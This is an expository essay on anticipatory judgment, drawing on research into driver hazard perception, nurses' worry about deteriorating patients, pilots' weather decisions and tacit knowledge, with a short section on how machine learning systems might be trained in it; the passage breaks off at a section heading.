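# Eliciting the Anticipatory Judgment of Experts and Training People and AI Systems in It

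## What anticipatory judgment is and how it differs from meeting a standard

Anticipatory judgment is the ability to recognise that a harmful event could develop and to act before there is direct evidence that it will. Several fields study it under different names, such as hazard perception in road safety and intuition or worry in nursing. Practitioners learn much of it through experience and often cannot explain how they do it, which makes it hard to teach to beginners or build into AI systems.

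A driver on a residential street with a 30 mph limit approaches a parked van and slows to 20. Nobody is in view, but the van is tall enough to hide a child. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, and the child, if there is one, is a latent hazard, meaning a possible source of harm that is not yet visible or active. The van is a precursor cue, an observable sign that a latent hazard may be present. Slowing down is a precaution, an action that reduces the chance of, or harm from, a hazard that may never materialise. Kahana-Levy et al. (2019) describe a finer classification of road hazards, by whether they have materialised and whether the driver can see them. A child fidgeting on the kerb is a visible hazard that has not materialised, while the child behind the van is both unmaterialised and hidden.

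A hospital nurse checks every hour on a patient whose vital signs are all normal but who has gone quiet since the morning and left lunch untouched. British hospitals grade patients with the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds points for each routine measurement, such as pulse or breathing rate, that is outside its normal range. For a patient who scores zero, the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets a minimum of one check every 12 hours. A colleague who came back after 12 hours would have met this minimum standard, meaning the conduct that a law, licence test, protocol or checklist requires, below which a practitioner is at fault.

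In the third case, a pilot flying by sight turns back while visibility and cloud are still within the legal limits. The cloud base has dropped twice in twenty minutes, and the temperature at the destination is nearing the point at which fog forms. If fog shuts the airfield, turning back was a hit, a precaution where the hazard was present. Pressing on into the fog would have been a miss. If the airfield stays clear, turning back was a false alarm, a precaution where the hazard was absent. These labels describe whether the act matched the hazard, not whether the decision was good. A pilot with strong grounds for turning back may have chosen well even if it was a false alarm, since a wasted trip is much less bad than a crash. The driver usually never learns which label applies, because a child may be behind the van and stay there, in which case slowing down was a hit that nobody counts.

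### Why minimum standards leave it out

The Highway Code includes the driver's precaution, but only as advice. Rule 206, in *Road users requiring extra care*, advises driving carefully and slowly past parked vehicles, especially ice cream vans, because children are more interested in ice cream than in traffic. Rule 146, in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, tells drivers to "try to anticipate what pedestrians and cyclists might do". According to the Code's *Introduction*, only rules worded with MUST or MUST NOT are law. Ignoring the others does not in itself lead to prosecution, though a court may use the lapse as evidence of liability.

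The speed limit is a MUST NOT, and it differs from advice to anticipate or drive slowly largely because an outsider can check whether a driver obeyed it. A camera can establish that a car was doing 34 in a 30 zone, but no instrument can establish that a driver tried to anticipate, and "slowly" has no number attached. The next rule in the Highway Code warns that the limit is an absolute maximum and may be unsafe in the conditions, so its drafters knew that keeping to the limit is not always enough. Rule 126 comes closest to a general principle of anticipation. It tells drivers to go at a speed that lets them stop well within the distance they can see to be clear, but a hidden child enters from the side, into road that looked clear a moment before. The law does forbid driving without due care and attention, and a court could apply that to someone who hit a child beside an ice cream van at 30,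 but a driver who passes a hundred such vans at 30 without hitting anyone is unlikely to be challenged.

A standard also has to serve everyone who works under it. The Royal College of Physicians (2017) is unusually open about this in its report on the warning score. Before the national score arrived in 2012, hospitals used scores with different measurements and weightings, and staff did not necessarily know the differences. The designers put standardisation first and would not let potentially endless argument over measurements and thresholds delay it. They insisted on a simple scale that used only signs staff already took routinely. By October 2017 more than 157,000 health service staff had taken up the online training, and an instruction for that many people cannot depend on how one patient looked yesterday. The uniform score is unsuitable for children under 16 and in pregnancy, and the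 College had to alter it for some patients with chronic breathing failure, whose readings are abnormal even when they are stable. However, it compared very favourably with 33 other scores on a database of almost 200,000 observations. Leaving out the nurse's judgment of the particular patient was probably a sensible trade-off.

Examiners also need to base scores on facts that everyone can see. A hazard perception test measures, usually on video, how early and how accurately a driver spots developing hazards. Learner drivers in Britain watch 14 clips containing 15 such hazards and can earn up to five points for each. In the official guidance, *Hazard perception test*, a parked car becomes a developing hazard only once its indicator flashes and it starts to pull out. Crundall, in *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers* (2016), calls the phases of a hazard potential,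 developing and actual, and notes that a response before the scoring window opens earns nothing. So a candidate who responds to the parked car alone, as the driver in the first case did, gets no credit, because the examiner needs an event on the film that nobody can dispute.

Raftery and Wundersitz, in *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (2026), raise the worry that scoring windows discount early responses, which could penalise the best drivers, but they report that investigations have not found this to affect the results of the tests in use. They also describe what the test contributes to safety as a minimum level of skill, so even a test of anticipation becomes a minimum standard when a licence depends on it.

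Some standards leave room for anticipatory judgment. *Setting the Next Vital Sign Observation Interval as a Learning Objective* (2025) notes that the current version of the warning score recommends how often to check a patient but also stresses clinical judgment in adjusting the interval. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, report that some hospital systems include a "worried" criterion, which lets a nurse call for help while the readings are still normal, because worry can come before any measurable change. Such a criterion permits nurses to act on worry but can hardly require them to worry, since nobody can audit a nurse for failing to do so.

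### Knowing more than one can tell

The nurse, if asked what was wrong with the quiet patient, might say only that "he didn't look right". The standard account of such answers comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. It rests on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that a person uses in practice but cannot fully put into words. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) opens with the example of people who can ride a bicycle but cannot say how they keep their balance, and who may even hold wrong beliefs about how they do it.

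Polanyi's explanation is that a person can be aware of something either by attending to it or by relying on it to attend to something else. A cyclist attends to the ride while relying on many small muscular adjustments, and a diagnostician attends to the illness while relying on colour, posture and tone of voice. People can name what they attend to, but are often unsure or ignorant of what they rely on. Trying to attend to both at once spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. He applied this to medicine, arguing that a textbook's list of symptoms for each disease is useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside.

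Polanyi cites a group of experiments that come close to showing anticipatory judgment on a small scale. Psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at their subjects and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but named the wrong syllables when questioned. Once someone had pointed out the right cues, people could readily observe them. Polanyi also allowed that studies of movement can recover some of the elements of a skill and help in training, though never all of it, because the learner still has to discover how to put the elements together. People who cannot explain what guides their judgment can therefore often do so with help.

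How much help an expert needs depends on why the knowledge is tacit. The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, and the physician Stephen Henry illustrated these with clinical examples in the Polanyi Society's journal in 2011. The three cases below loosely follow Collins's division.

Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has asked for it. In Henry's example, a doctor who is running late does not notice that the patient is annoyed, but would have with a little more attention or a remark from the patient. Henry and two colleagues had filmed routine consultations and interviewed doctors and patients about the recordings, and most of the comments were about things like this. That is encouraging for anyone who plans to interview experts, but the comments include only what people managed to say, so we cannot tell from them how much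 was left unsaid.

Other knowledge has become automatic. A driver who once thought through every mirror check now makes it without noticing, and any account the driver gives of it may be a reconstruction. Instruments can supplement such accounts. *Long-lasting virtual motorcycle-riding trainer effectiveness* describes an experiment in which drivers watched film of hazards while researchers measured the electrical conductance of their skin, which changes with arousal. Experienced drivers showed more anticipatory responses than people who had driven under 1,000 miles. The skin response is a sign that the body has registered a risk, but it does not identify the cue that triggered it. Collins's somatic category is wider and covers whatever people cannot access because of the limits of the human body, but he holds that it too could in principle become explicit.

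The hard case is knowledge that may be impossible to put into words. Collins argued that judgments resting on social context can never be made fully explicit. Henry's example is a flow chart for diagnosing a rash, which is useful only to a doctor who can already tell a rash from a bruise or a burn. For a driver, the equivalent might be sensing whether teenagers at the kerb are about to dash across or are only fooling about. Charles Lowney, a philosopher writing in the same issue, thought Collins had separated what can and can't be made explicit too sharply. He wanted to allow for knowledge that words can convey indirectly, or more and more fully but never completely.

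Henry also doubted that a machine could reliably identify a rash that changed its shape and position. That doubt now looks mistaken. Neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers) can recognise many skin conditions after training on labelled photographs, without anyone writing down the rule. Collins's claim about words still holds, because the knowledge is no more explicit than before. But it doesn't follow that knowledge nobody can state can't be passed on, since examples may convey it where instructions cannot.

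Experts can't reliably tell which of these cases they are in. Collins concedes that all of his categories feel the same to a doctor. The only way to find out is to try to elicit the knowledge.

### Fast reactions, general caution and rules

Anticipation is different from quick reflexes, though the two are easily confused. The RAC, a British motoring organisation, cites the Highway Code's figures for thinking distance, which is how far a car travels before the driver brakes: 9 metres at 30 mph and 6 metres at 20 mph. Those figures assume a reaction time of 0.67 seconds. When Brake, a road safety charity, asked the Transport Research Laboratory for evidence, the Laboratory gave an average of 1.5 seconds, or about 20 metres at 30 mph. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead, the average driver at that speed reaches the child before braking. At 20 mph, the same driver travels about 13 metres before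 braking, so the brakes go on just before the car reaches the child. The driver who slowed for the van needed no special reflexes because slowing down had already shortened the thinking distance.

Crundall separated the two abilities experimentally. An ordinary button-press test combines how soon people predict a hazard, how fast they process it and how much danger they want to see before they respond. Crundall cut the film to black immediately before the hazard and asked viewers what would happen next, so their speed didn't matter and they didn't have to decide whether the event was dangerous enough to report. In three experiments, experienced drivers still did better than novices.

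The blacked-out film also helps to separate anticipation from general caution. Of the eight components of hazard perception that Raftery and Wundersitz list, the first few concern finding the hazard, while later ones concern the driver's confidence and tolerance for risk. Someone who drives at 20 mph on every street will also pass the van slowly, and on that street will look like the expert. A paired control can distinguish the two drivers. It is a test scene identical to the hazard scene except that the hazard or its cue has been removed. Without the van, the expert speeds up while the cautious driver stays at 20 mph.

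Rule-following can imitate anticipation more closely, because a rule can contain an expert's cue, as the line about ice cream vans does. A learner who memorises that line will slow in the right place, and "slow beside every parked van" would cover more streets. Neither rule covers a ball rolling out of a gateway or a taxi that has stopped with its door ajar. Someone with anticipatory judgment recognises these as signs of the same sort of danger, even if no instructor ever mentioned them. The difference between memorising a rule and having the judgment therefore shows in how a learner responds to cues the rule doesn't list.

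### What a machine would have to learn

Most modern AI systems come from machine learning, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its output fits some target. A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that such a system uses to choose an action from what it observes, such as braking in response to camera images. Training data are the examples used to adjust the policy. They may be demonstrations, which record what an expert observed and did, or critiques, in which an expert ranks, corrects, scores or comments on someone else's action. Training can also use a reward, a number that grades each result, and the computer adjusts the policy to raise the total. The choice of reward matters a good deal here because one that only subtracts points for speeding gives the same score to a policy that slows for the van and one that does not. A language model is a network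 trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and developers can then shape it to answer questions or carry out tasks. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as a few thousand judgments by senior nurses.

This raises two questions about both human learners and AI systems. The first is whether interviews, practice or training data can transfer anticipatory judgment from the people who have it, and whether learners can then use it only in situations like those of the training (near transfer) or also in situations of a different kind (far transfer). The second is how to tell whether the transfer has worked. A safe outcome is weak evidence, because on most days there is no child behind the van, and the expert, the timid driver, the learner with a memorised rule and the driver who never slowed all pass it safely.

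## How experts see a hazard before it appears

The driver who slows for the parked van does several things within a second or two. The driver looks at the van, although the road ahead is clear, and registers its height as a precursor cue. A tall vehicle parked on a residential street is a familiar pattern, and it brings to mind a child stepping out just as the car draws level. The driver then eases off the accelerator. Afterwards, the driver could probably describe slowing down and perhaps seeing the van, but not much in between. Psychologists have had to reconstruct the rest from eye movements, interrupted films and interviews.

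### Situation awareness and recognition-primed decisions

Mica Endsley, an engineer who began by studying military pilots, used the term "situation awareness" for the knowledge that such a driver builds up, and divided it into three levels. In Crundall's summary, these are perceiving the elements of a scene, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and projecting where they will be in the near future. The levels help to locate a failure. A novice who never looks at the van has failed at perception. One who sees it only as something to steer round has failed at understanding, and one who realises that it blocks the view but doesn't imagine anybody behind it has failed at projection.

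The levels explain less about how people get from one to the next. Ventsislavova, in *Evaluating Hazard Perception and Prediction Across Different Countries*, accepts that good situation awareness goes with good hazard perception, but finds that the theory doesn't explain well how drivers pick elements out of a scene and choose a response. Projection is also harder to picture for latent hazards. A driver can extend the path of a cyclist already in view by a second or two, but the child behind the van has no visible path, so the driver has to imagine both the child and the movement.

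The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the recognition-primed decision model in the 1980s after interviewing American fire commanders about difficult incidents. Most commanders described doing the first thing that came to mind, rather than weighing a few options against each other as the researchers had expected. According to the model, acting on the first idea works because the commander recognises the situation as a familiar type, and so knows which cues to watch, what should happen next, what the crew can realistically achieve and what usually works. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the usual action, and adjusts it or looks for another only if the imagined action goes wrong.

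Klein's best-known case, from *Sources of Power* (1998), is close to anticipatory judgment. A lieutenant led a crew into a house to fight what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the living room was hotter and quieter than a kitchen fire should have made it. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor they had been standing on collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The lieutenant had not suspected a basement fire and attributed the decision to a sixth sense. In Klein's account, the cue was the mismatch between the conditions in the room and what the lieutenant expected from a kitchen fire. An expert can therefore act on a hazard without having identified it, if they know well enough how things normally go.

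The evidence for the model is weakened by its reliance largely on people recalling their own decisions, since a commander who compared two options in half a second might not remember doing so. Still, the two models fit together reasonably well. Endsley's describes what a driver needs to know, while Klein's explains how the driver can know it so quickly and why a precaution comes to mind along with the danger. Road safety researchers have borrowed mostly from Endsley, partly because the third level suggests the obvious test of stopping the scene and asking what comes next.

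### Where experienced drivers look

In *How does drivers' visual search change as a function of experience?*, Robbins and Chapman (2019) pooled eye-tracking studies that compared novices with experienced drivers. Novices searched less widely from side to side. The groups did not differ overall in how many fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) they made, how long each one lasted or how far their gaze ranged up and down. Novices may therefore gain more from learning to look to the sides than from learning to look further down the road. *Hazard Perception in Driving* (Cao, Samuel and colleagues, 2022), a review of 69 studies, reports that experienced drivers also search more widely up and down, but it bases this on two studies, from 1972 and 1998, so the pooled result is probably more reliable.

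Searching widely is of little use unless drivers look at the right things in time. In *Some hazards are more attractive than others*, Crundall, Chapman and colleagues (2012) had drivers with different levels of experience approach a series of hazards in a simulator. Learners took longer to look at the hazards and were especially likely to miss those concealed by the surroundings. Crundall later reported that experienced drivers in the same work were also more likely to look at precursor cues before the hazard appeared. Some researchers count a glance only if the driver makes it from within the hazard's "launch zone", which Cao and colleagues describe as the stretch of road where a driver should begin glancing towards the hazard to have time to act.

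Drivers can look at a hazard without recognizing it. In *Cross-cultural effects on drivers' hazard perception*, Lim, Sheppard and Crundall showed British and Malaysian drivers films of traffic and asked them to click a mouse when they saw a hazard developing. In 96.5% of the cases where a driver failed to identify the hazard, eye tracking showed that the driver had looked straight at it at least once. These hazards were already in view and on course to block the car, so nearly all the failures occurred after the driver had looked at the hazard. An experiment with still pictures, cited by Malone and Brünken in *Detection or Appraisal*, also supports this. Novices looked at hazards as fast as expert drivers did but took longer to evaluate them.

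Eye movements are a rough guide to anticipation, because a driver can look at a van without thinking of a child who might step out from behind it, and can notice a moving car in peripheral vision without looking directly at it. Cao and colleagues recommend that researchers also ask drivers to name the hazard they have seen. This is sensible for a visible hazard such as a cyclist, but less so for a latent one, which the driver may have allowed for without naming it.

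### Visible and hidden hazards

Experience helps more with some kinds of hazard than with others. The earlier division of hazards into visible or hidden and actual or potential comes from Avinoam Borowsky and colleagues. Crundall and colleagues instead divide hazards by how the cue relates to the danger. Sometimes the cue is the hazard itself, such as a pedestrian on the pavement who then steps into the road, and the driver has to predict that person's behaviour. In other cases the cue is part of the surroundings, such as the van, and the driver has to infer a separate hazard from it. In the simulator study, the second kind distinguished experienced drivers from learners better than the first.

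In *Facilitating hazard awareness skills among drivers regardless of age and experience*, Kahana-Levy, Shavitzky-Golkin and colleagues (2019) showed short films of Israeli roads to 21 experienced drivers and 16 drivers aged 17 or 18, and asked them to press a button whenever they identified a hazard. The table gives the number who pressed it the first time they saw each film.

| Film | State of the hazard | Experienced drivers (of 21) | Young novices (of 16) |
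|---|---|---|---|
| A car bursts out of a side road and the car in front stops suddenly | Visible and actual | 19 | 12 |
| A pedestrian comes out from behind a parked bus | Hidden, then visible and actual | 20 | 14 |
| A parked truck near a crossing could be hiding a pedestrian, but nobody appears | Hidden and potential throughout | 13 | 7 |

The truck is essentially the same hazard as the parked van in the earlier example, and it drew the fewest responses from both groups. More of the experienced drivers responded to it, as expected (62% against 44%), but with so few people and a single film of each kind, the difference could easily be chance. It may be more striking that eight experienced drivers did not respond. They may have missed the truck, or they may have seen it, made a mental note and decided that a truck with nobody in sight did not yet call for a button press.

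It is also hard to say which objects should count as cues. A city street has dozens of things that could hide a pedestrian, and a driver who treated them all as cues would have to drive slowly everywhere. Cao and colleagues would count a large object only where something else in the scene, such as a school crossing sign or a bus stop with a crosswalk, makes a hidden road user likely. On that view, the precursor cue is the combination of the object and its surroundings. The truck in the Israeli film qualifies because it stands a few metres before a crosswalk, and the van in the earlier example because of the houses around it.

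### Asking what happens next

The usual hazard perception test can't show what the eight drivers were thinking, because it records when they pressed, not what they expected. The alternative is a hazard prediction test, such as Crundall's with the blacked-out films. Crundall's first experiment used 30 films with a hazard, plus 10 without one to discourage guessing. After each film, drivers said what the hazard's source was, where it was and what was about to happen, and each clear and correct answer earned two points. Experienced drivers scored 77.8% and novices 54.1%. In a second experiment, with different drivers, the scores were 79.9% and 69.5%.

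The size of the gap is somewhat doubtful. All the drivers were students, and in the first experiment the 15 "experienced" ones had held a licence for an average of 3.7 years, against 2.1 for the 15 novices. In the second experiment the groups differed more in experience (6.4 years against 1.8) but less in score. The direction of the result has held up much better than any estimate of its size.

The screen has to go black at the end of the clip for the test to distinguish experienced drivers from novices. Crundall reports that the test no longer separated the groups when researchers froze the last frame and left it up. A frozen frame gives everyone time to search for the cue, so novices can evidently use a cue once they have found it. Experienced drivers seem to have the habit of picking it up while the scene is still moving.

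Accuracy also depends on when the film stops. In the second experiment, Crundall ended some films immediately before the hazard, some about 0.8 seconds earlier and some about 1.25 seconds earlier, when the cue first came into view. Average accuracy was 88.1% at the latest stopping point, 79.1% at the middle one and 56.9% at the earliest. Experienced drivers kept their lead at all three points, and its size did not change reliably as the cues became fainter. So experienced drivers can use early, subtle cues, but they are also much less accurate when they have only those cues.

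Researchers disagree about how much effort it takes to predict a hazard. If experienced drivers simply match scenes to stored patterns, as Klein's model suggests, prediction should be nearly effortless for them. Consistent with this, Crundall found that only novices did worse on the longest films, which averaged 44 seconds, though the evidence that film length affected the two groups differently was marginal. Cao and colleagues likewise describe a study in which sleepiness slowed novices' responses to hazards but not those of experienced drivers. However, in an earlier experiment by McKenna and Farrand, calling out random letters while watching for hazards impaired experienced drivers more than novices, bringing them down to the novices' level. Crundall suggests that predicting the event takes little effort and that the effort lies in judging how dangerous it would be. That would reconcile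 the results, but it doesn't show that experienced drivers still anticipate hazards well while on the phone.

#### The Malaysian studies

The usual test failed most clearly in the British-Malaysian experiment with the mouse clicks. The 98 drivers watched 40 films, half from each country. Experienced drivers in both countries responded no faster than novices and identified no more hazards. Malaysian drivers responded more slowly than British ones and to fewer hazards, although they looked at the hazards just as soon. Lim and colleagues concluded that Malaysian drivers want to see more danger before they call something a hazard, possibly because they see so much of it on their roads, where the death rate was about eight times Britain's.

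In *A predictive hazard perception paradigm differentiates driving experience cross-culturally*, Lim, Sheppard and Crundall then cut the same films just before the hazard and asked 77 British and Malaysian drivers to choose among four descriptions of what happened next. Experienced drivers now did better than novices, but only on the British films, where they led by 0.72 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread), a fairly large gap. On the Malaysian films the lead was 0.08, which is practically nothing. The pattern was the same for drivers from both countries, so the prediction test did separate experienced Malaysian drivers from Malaysian novices, but only when it used films of British roads.

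The most likely explanation is that the cues in the Malaysian films were too easy to see. Novices scored better on those films than on the British ones, while experienced drivers scored about the same on both. Lim and colleagues note that the Malaysian roads were more cluttered and the cues generally stood out more, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the films varied a good deal within each country. The first test may have failed for a related reason. The cue was something other than the hazard itself in only five of its 40 films, and experience helps most with hazards of that kind. Neither experiment had very experienced drivers either, since every "experienced" group averaged less than five years with a licence.

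British drivers also predicted more accurately than Malaysian ones. The prediction test does not depend on how much danger a person needs to see before calling something a hazard, so different thresholds cannot fully explain the gap. Practice may account for some of it, because every fully licensed British driver had prepared for a hazard perception test. *A comparison of hazard perception and hazard prediction tests*, by Ventsislavova, Crundall and colleagues, reported a clearer result from China, Spain and the UK, using the same films for both tests and about 50 drivers per country in each. Scores on the hazard perception test differed between nationalities but not between novice and experienced drivers, even in Britain. The prediction test separated novices from experienced drivers and showed no differences between nationalities.

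Ventsislavova describes a Lithuanian study in which novices with higher prediction scores reported fewer crashes. This is encouraging, but the correlation can't show that better prediction prevented crashes. The British-Malaysian drivers' confidence in their answers was unrelated to whether the answers were right. This fits Polanyi's argument that people don't know what they rely on, and it suggests that choosing experts by how sure they sound is risky.

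### What nurses notice

The evidence on nurses comes from hospital wards rather than laboratories, so it concerns real patients but gives researchers much less control. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies of what makes nurses worry about adults on general wards. They extracted 170 descriptions, merged the synonyms into 37 signs and symptoms, and grouped those under 10 indicators:

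- changes in breathing
- changes in circulation, such as pale or clammy skin
- temperature, including shivering fits
- changes in mental state
- agitation
- pain
- a recovery that is not going as expected
- the patient's own report of feeling unwell
- the nurse's impression that the patient does not look right
- knowing that something is wrong without being able to give a reason

Seven of the 18 studies reported that nurses became worried before a patient's vital signs got worse. Some of the signs that worried them were fairly ordinary measurements, which had often changed too little to set off an alarm. Others were things no monitor records, such as a patient pressing the call button more often or being unable to get comfortable in or out of bed.

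Many of the nurses' descriptions are comparisons. They described a patient who was paler than usual, was breathing only a little faster than the day before, or did not have their normal face. Much as in the lieutenant's living room, the cue is a departure from what the expert expected, not a value that would be alarming in anyone. The nurse who noticed that a patient had gone quiet since the morning needed to know how the patient had been earlier. This helps explain why a score with the same thresholds for every patient misses such cues.

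The review also offers evidence on how much of this nurses can put into words. Of the 13 studies that drew on nurses' own accounts, 11 included knowing without a reason. The other five analysed calls to hospital emergency teams that staff had logged under "worried", and none of those recorded a gut feeling or the nurse's general impression. Nurses who have to justify a call may find a more respectable reason to give, or gut feelings may come up mainly when an interviewer asks. Either way, a researcher who had only the call records would find less sign of gut feelings than one who talked to nurses.

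Most of this evidence is retrospective, which Douw and colleagues say might have biased it. A nurse will remember worrying about a patient who then collapsed, but probably not about one who went home. Studies that start from patients who deteriorated can show that worry sometimes comes first, but not how often it is a false alarm.

#### The Worry Factor study

To find that out, researchers have to record the worry before anyone knows the outcome. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) did this in *The fifth vital sign?*, a study on four wards of the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital. At the start of each shift, nurses gave every patient a "Worry Factor" from 0 to 4 and updated it if it changed. Scores of 0 and 1 meant the nurse did not think the patient was actively deteriorating, and scores from 2 to 4 meant increasing worry or certainty that the patient was. The study covered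 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient for one shift) and 169 outcome events: 86 calls to the rapid response team, 76 transfers to intensive care and seven resuscitation calls.

On an average day, a patient had a 0.15% chance of deteriorating enough to need a transfer to intensive care. The chance was 2.6% after a Worry Factor score of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a score of 4 alone. Scores of 3 or 4 were 17.8 times as common before a transfer as when no transfer followed, and a score of 4 was 40.4 times as common. These figures are called likelihood ratios. The area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case that ended in a transfer had a higher score than one that did not, was 0.92 with the scores grouped into three bands. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1.

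Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that this is better than most published early warning scores. But they did not compare the nurses with such a score on the same patients, and the nurses could see the vital signs, so the study can't show how much the nurses' worry added to the vital signs. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the nurses were relying on intuition or reasoning deliberately. And because a nurse's score of 2 or more meant that the nurse thought deterioration had already begun, the study partly measured how well nurses noticed deterioration early, not just how well they foresaw it.

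The nurses' worry could also affect the outcomes. When a nurse's score rose to 2 or above during a shift, the nurse called a doctor or other clinician in 93% to 98% of cases. Such a call could lead to a transfer that might not otherwise have happened, making the worry look more accurate than it was. This matters most for the finding that 63% of patients with a score of 4 had a rapid response call within a day, since a worried nurse can bring about that call. A doctor's visit could also prevent the deterioration, making a sound judgment look like a false alarm. These data don't show which effect was larger.

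Reviewing individual cases avoids some of this problem. Three reviewers who did not know the nurse's score examined the records of 492 episodes in which a nurse had suspected deterioration, and a majority agreed with the nurse in 380 of them (77%). The figure was 68% for nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% for the rest. This gap is real but modest, and it reflects only how often nurses were right when they worried. Novices may also have missed more cases, as novice drivers miss more hazards, but the review could not show this because the reviewers did not look for patients whom nobody had worried about.

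Later researchers have tried to make worry more uniform by breaking it into parts. On one such scale, nurses rate nine aspects of the patient, such as facial expression, skin colour and gaze, from 0 to 2, and a total of five or more marks the patient as high risk. Zhao, Zhao and Liu (2024), in *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, object that its designers did not clearly distinguish a sign that is "present" from one that is "very present", and that the data came from a single hospital. They would use the scale alongside the standard warning score. They also object that different nurses might apply the Worry Factor differently, because it comes with no clinical clues to guide them. At the Mayo Clinic, a bedside nurse and a senior nurse agreed 93% of the time on whether a patient was deteriorating, but since about 96% of shifts began with a score of 0 or 1, two nurses who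 hardly ever worried would have agreed nearly as often. The CONCERN warning system infers worry from what nurses do instead of asking them to rate it.

### How pilots read the weather

A pilot flying by sight has minutes to respond to a hazard where a driver has seconds, but the signs of worsening weather are gradual and easy to explain away one at a time. In *Expertise in Aeronautical Weather-Related Decision Making* (1995), the psychologists Mark Wiggins and David O'Hare gave private and commercial pilots flight problems on a computer and tracked what information each pilot called up before deciding. The more experienced pilots searched less before deciding and went back less to what they had already read. Klein's model would predict this, because someone who recognises the type of situation also knows which facts matter in it.

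However, noticing through a windscreen that the cloud has come down is harder than choosing from labelled items on a screen. In later work, Wiggins and O'Hare drew on experienced pilots to identify the visual cues that warn of worsening weather, such as changes in the cloud base and in visibility, and built a training programme around them. These cues resemble the nurses' comparisons. A pilot can predict little from a single look at a cloud base within the legal limit, but a base that has dropped twice in twenty minutes suggests where it will be in another twenty. To make that prediction, the pilot has to remember how the cloud looked earlier and have flown in enough weather to know how such a trend usually continues.

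### What acting early achieves

None of the driving tests described so far measures whether the driver takes the precaution. A driver can correctly predict what the child will do and still not slow down. Some researchers also ask what manoeuvre the driver would make, but Cao and colleagues treat that as decision and response, separate from hazard perception. Yet the precaution protects the child, and simple arithmetic shows why it has to come so early.

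A car's stopping distance is the distance it travels while the driver reacts plus the distance it travels while braking. If the speed is *v*, the reaction time *t* and the deceleration *a*, the total is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. Suppose the driver takes one second to react and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. At 35 km/h (9.7 metres per second), the car travels 9.7 metres before braking and 6.8 metres during it, for a total of about 16.5 metres. If a child steps out 17 metres ahead, the car stops just short of the child.

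At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres before the driver touches the brake, so only 3.1 metres are left. Braking over that distance barely slows the car, and it hits the child at about 44 km/h. A 43% higher starting speed results in a serious collision instead of none because the car covers most of the available distance while the driver reacts, and braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

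The driver could not realistically make up the difference by reacting faster. A driver travelling at 50 km/h would have to start braking within 0.23 seconds of the child appearing to stop in 17 metres. According to Cao and colleagues, a simple reaction, such as pressing a button at a signal, typically takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, and a driver also has to recognise the child and move a foot to the brake.

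To reach the van at 35 km/h, a driver has to start slowing well before it. Slowing from 50 km/h at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes about two seconds and 25 metres, and the driver has to recognise the van as a cue before that. Even the earliest stopping point in Crundall's films came only about 1.25 seconds before the hazard, and a car at 50 km/h covers 17 metres in that time. A driver who first recognised the danger at that point and took a second to start braking would get full marks on the test but would hit the child at more than 40 km/h.

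## When an expert's precaution is worth copying

A driver who slows beside every parked van may be showing good judgment or following an old habit, and a passenger can't tell which. The precaution is worth copying only if a parked van predicts harm and slowing down is worth the delay. A driver can be right that a van raises the risk and still be wrong to slow down, if the increase is negligible.

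### Whether the cue predicts harm

Gary Klein formed a high opinion of intuition from interviewing fire commanders. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had come to distrust it, partly because of his time assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. The two spent several years looking for the source of their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argue that intuition is reliable only under two conditions. The environment must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between identifiable cues and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

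An environment can have high validity even when outcomes are uncertain. In poker, for example, good players can learn which bets are favourable, although they lose many of them. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, so an experienced commander's unease about the floor deserves attention. A trader's hunch about a share price deserves much less, because the price already reflects any public information that could predict it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expert judgment can be good, but only under conditions that researchers can specify.

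James Shanteau had earlier compared whole professions and, according to Kahneman and Klein's summary, found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, among others. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did poorly. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, thought this difference between professions explained why researchers disagreed so much about experts. Those who studied decisions had looked mainly at people who predict behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had looked at experts in fields with stable subject matter, such as physics.

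Anticipating a child behind a van looks more like the first group's work, because the scene changes constantly, the driver has to predict behaviour, and feedback is scarce. But test pilots did well in a changing environment, so a changing scene does not rule out expertise.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is normal. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe and poor at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters do better with routine temperature and rainfall than with hail, which is a little worrying because anticipatory judgment mostly concerns rare events. A nurse who is excellent at predicting which patients will need more pain relief may be no better than a colleague at predicting which will collapse.

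#### Experts against formulas

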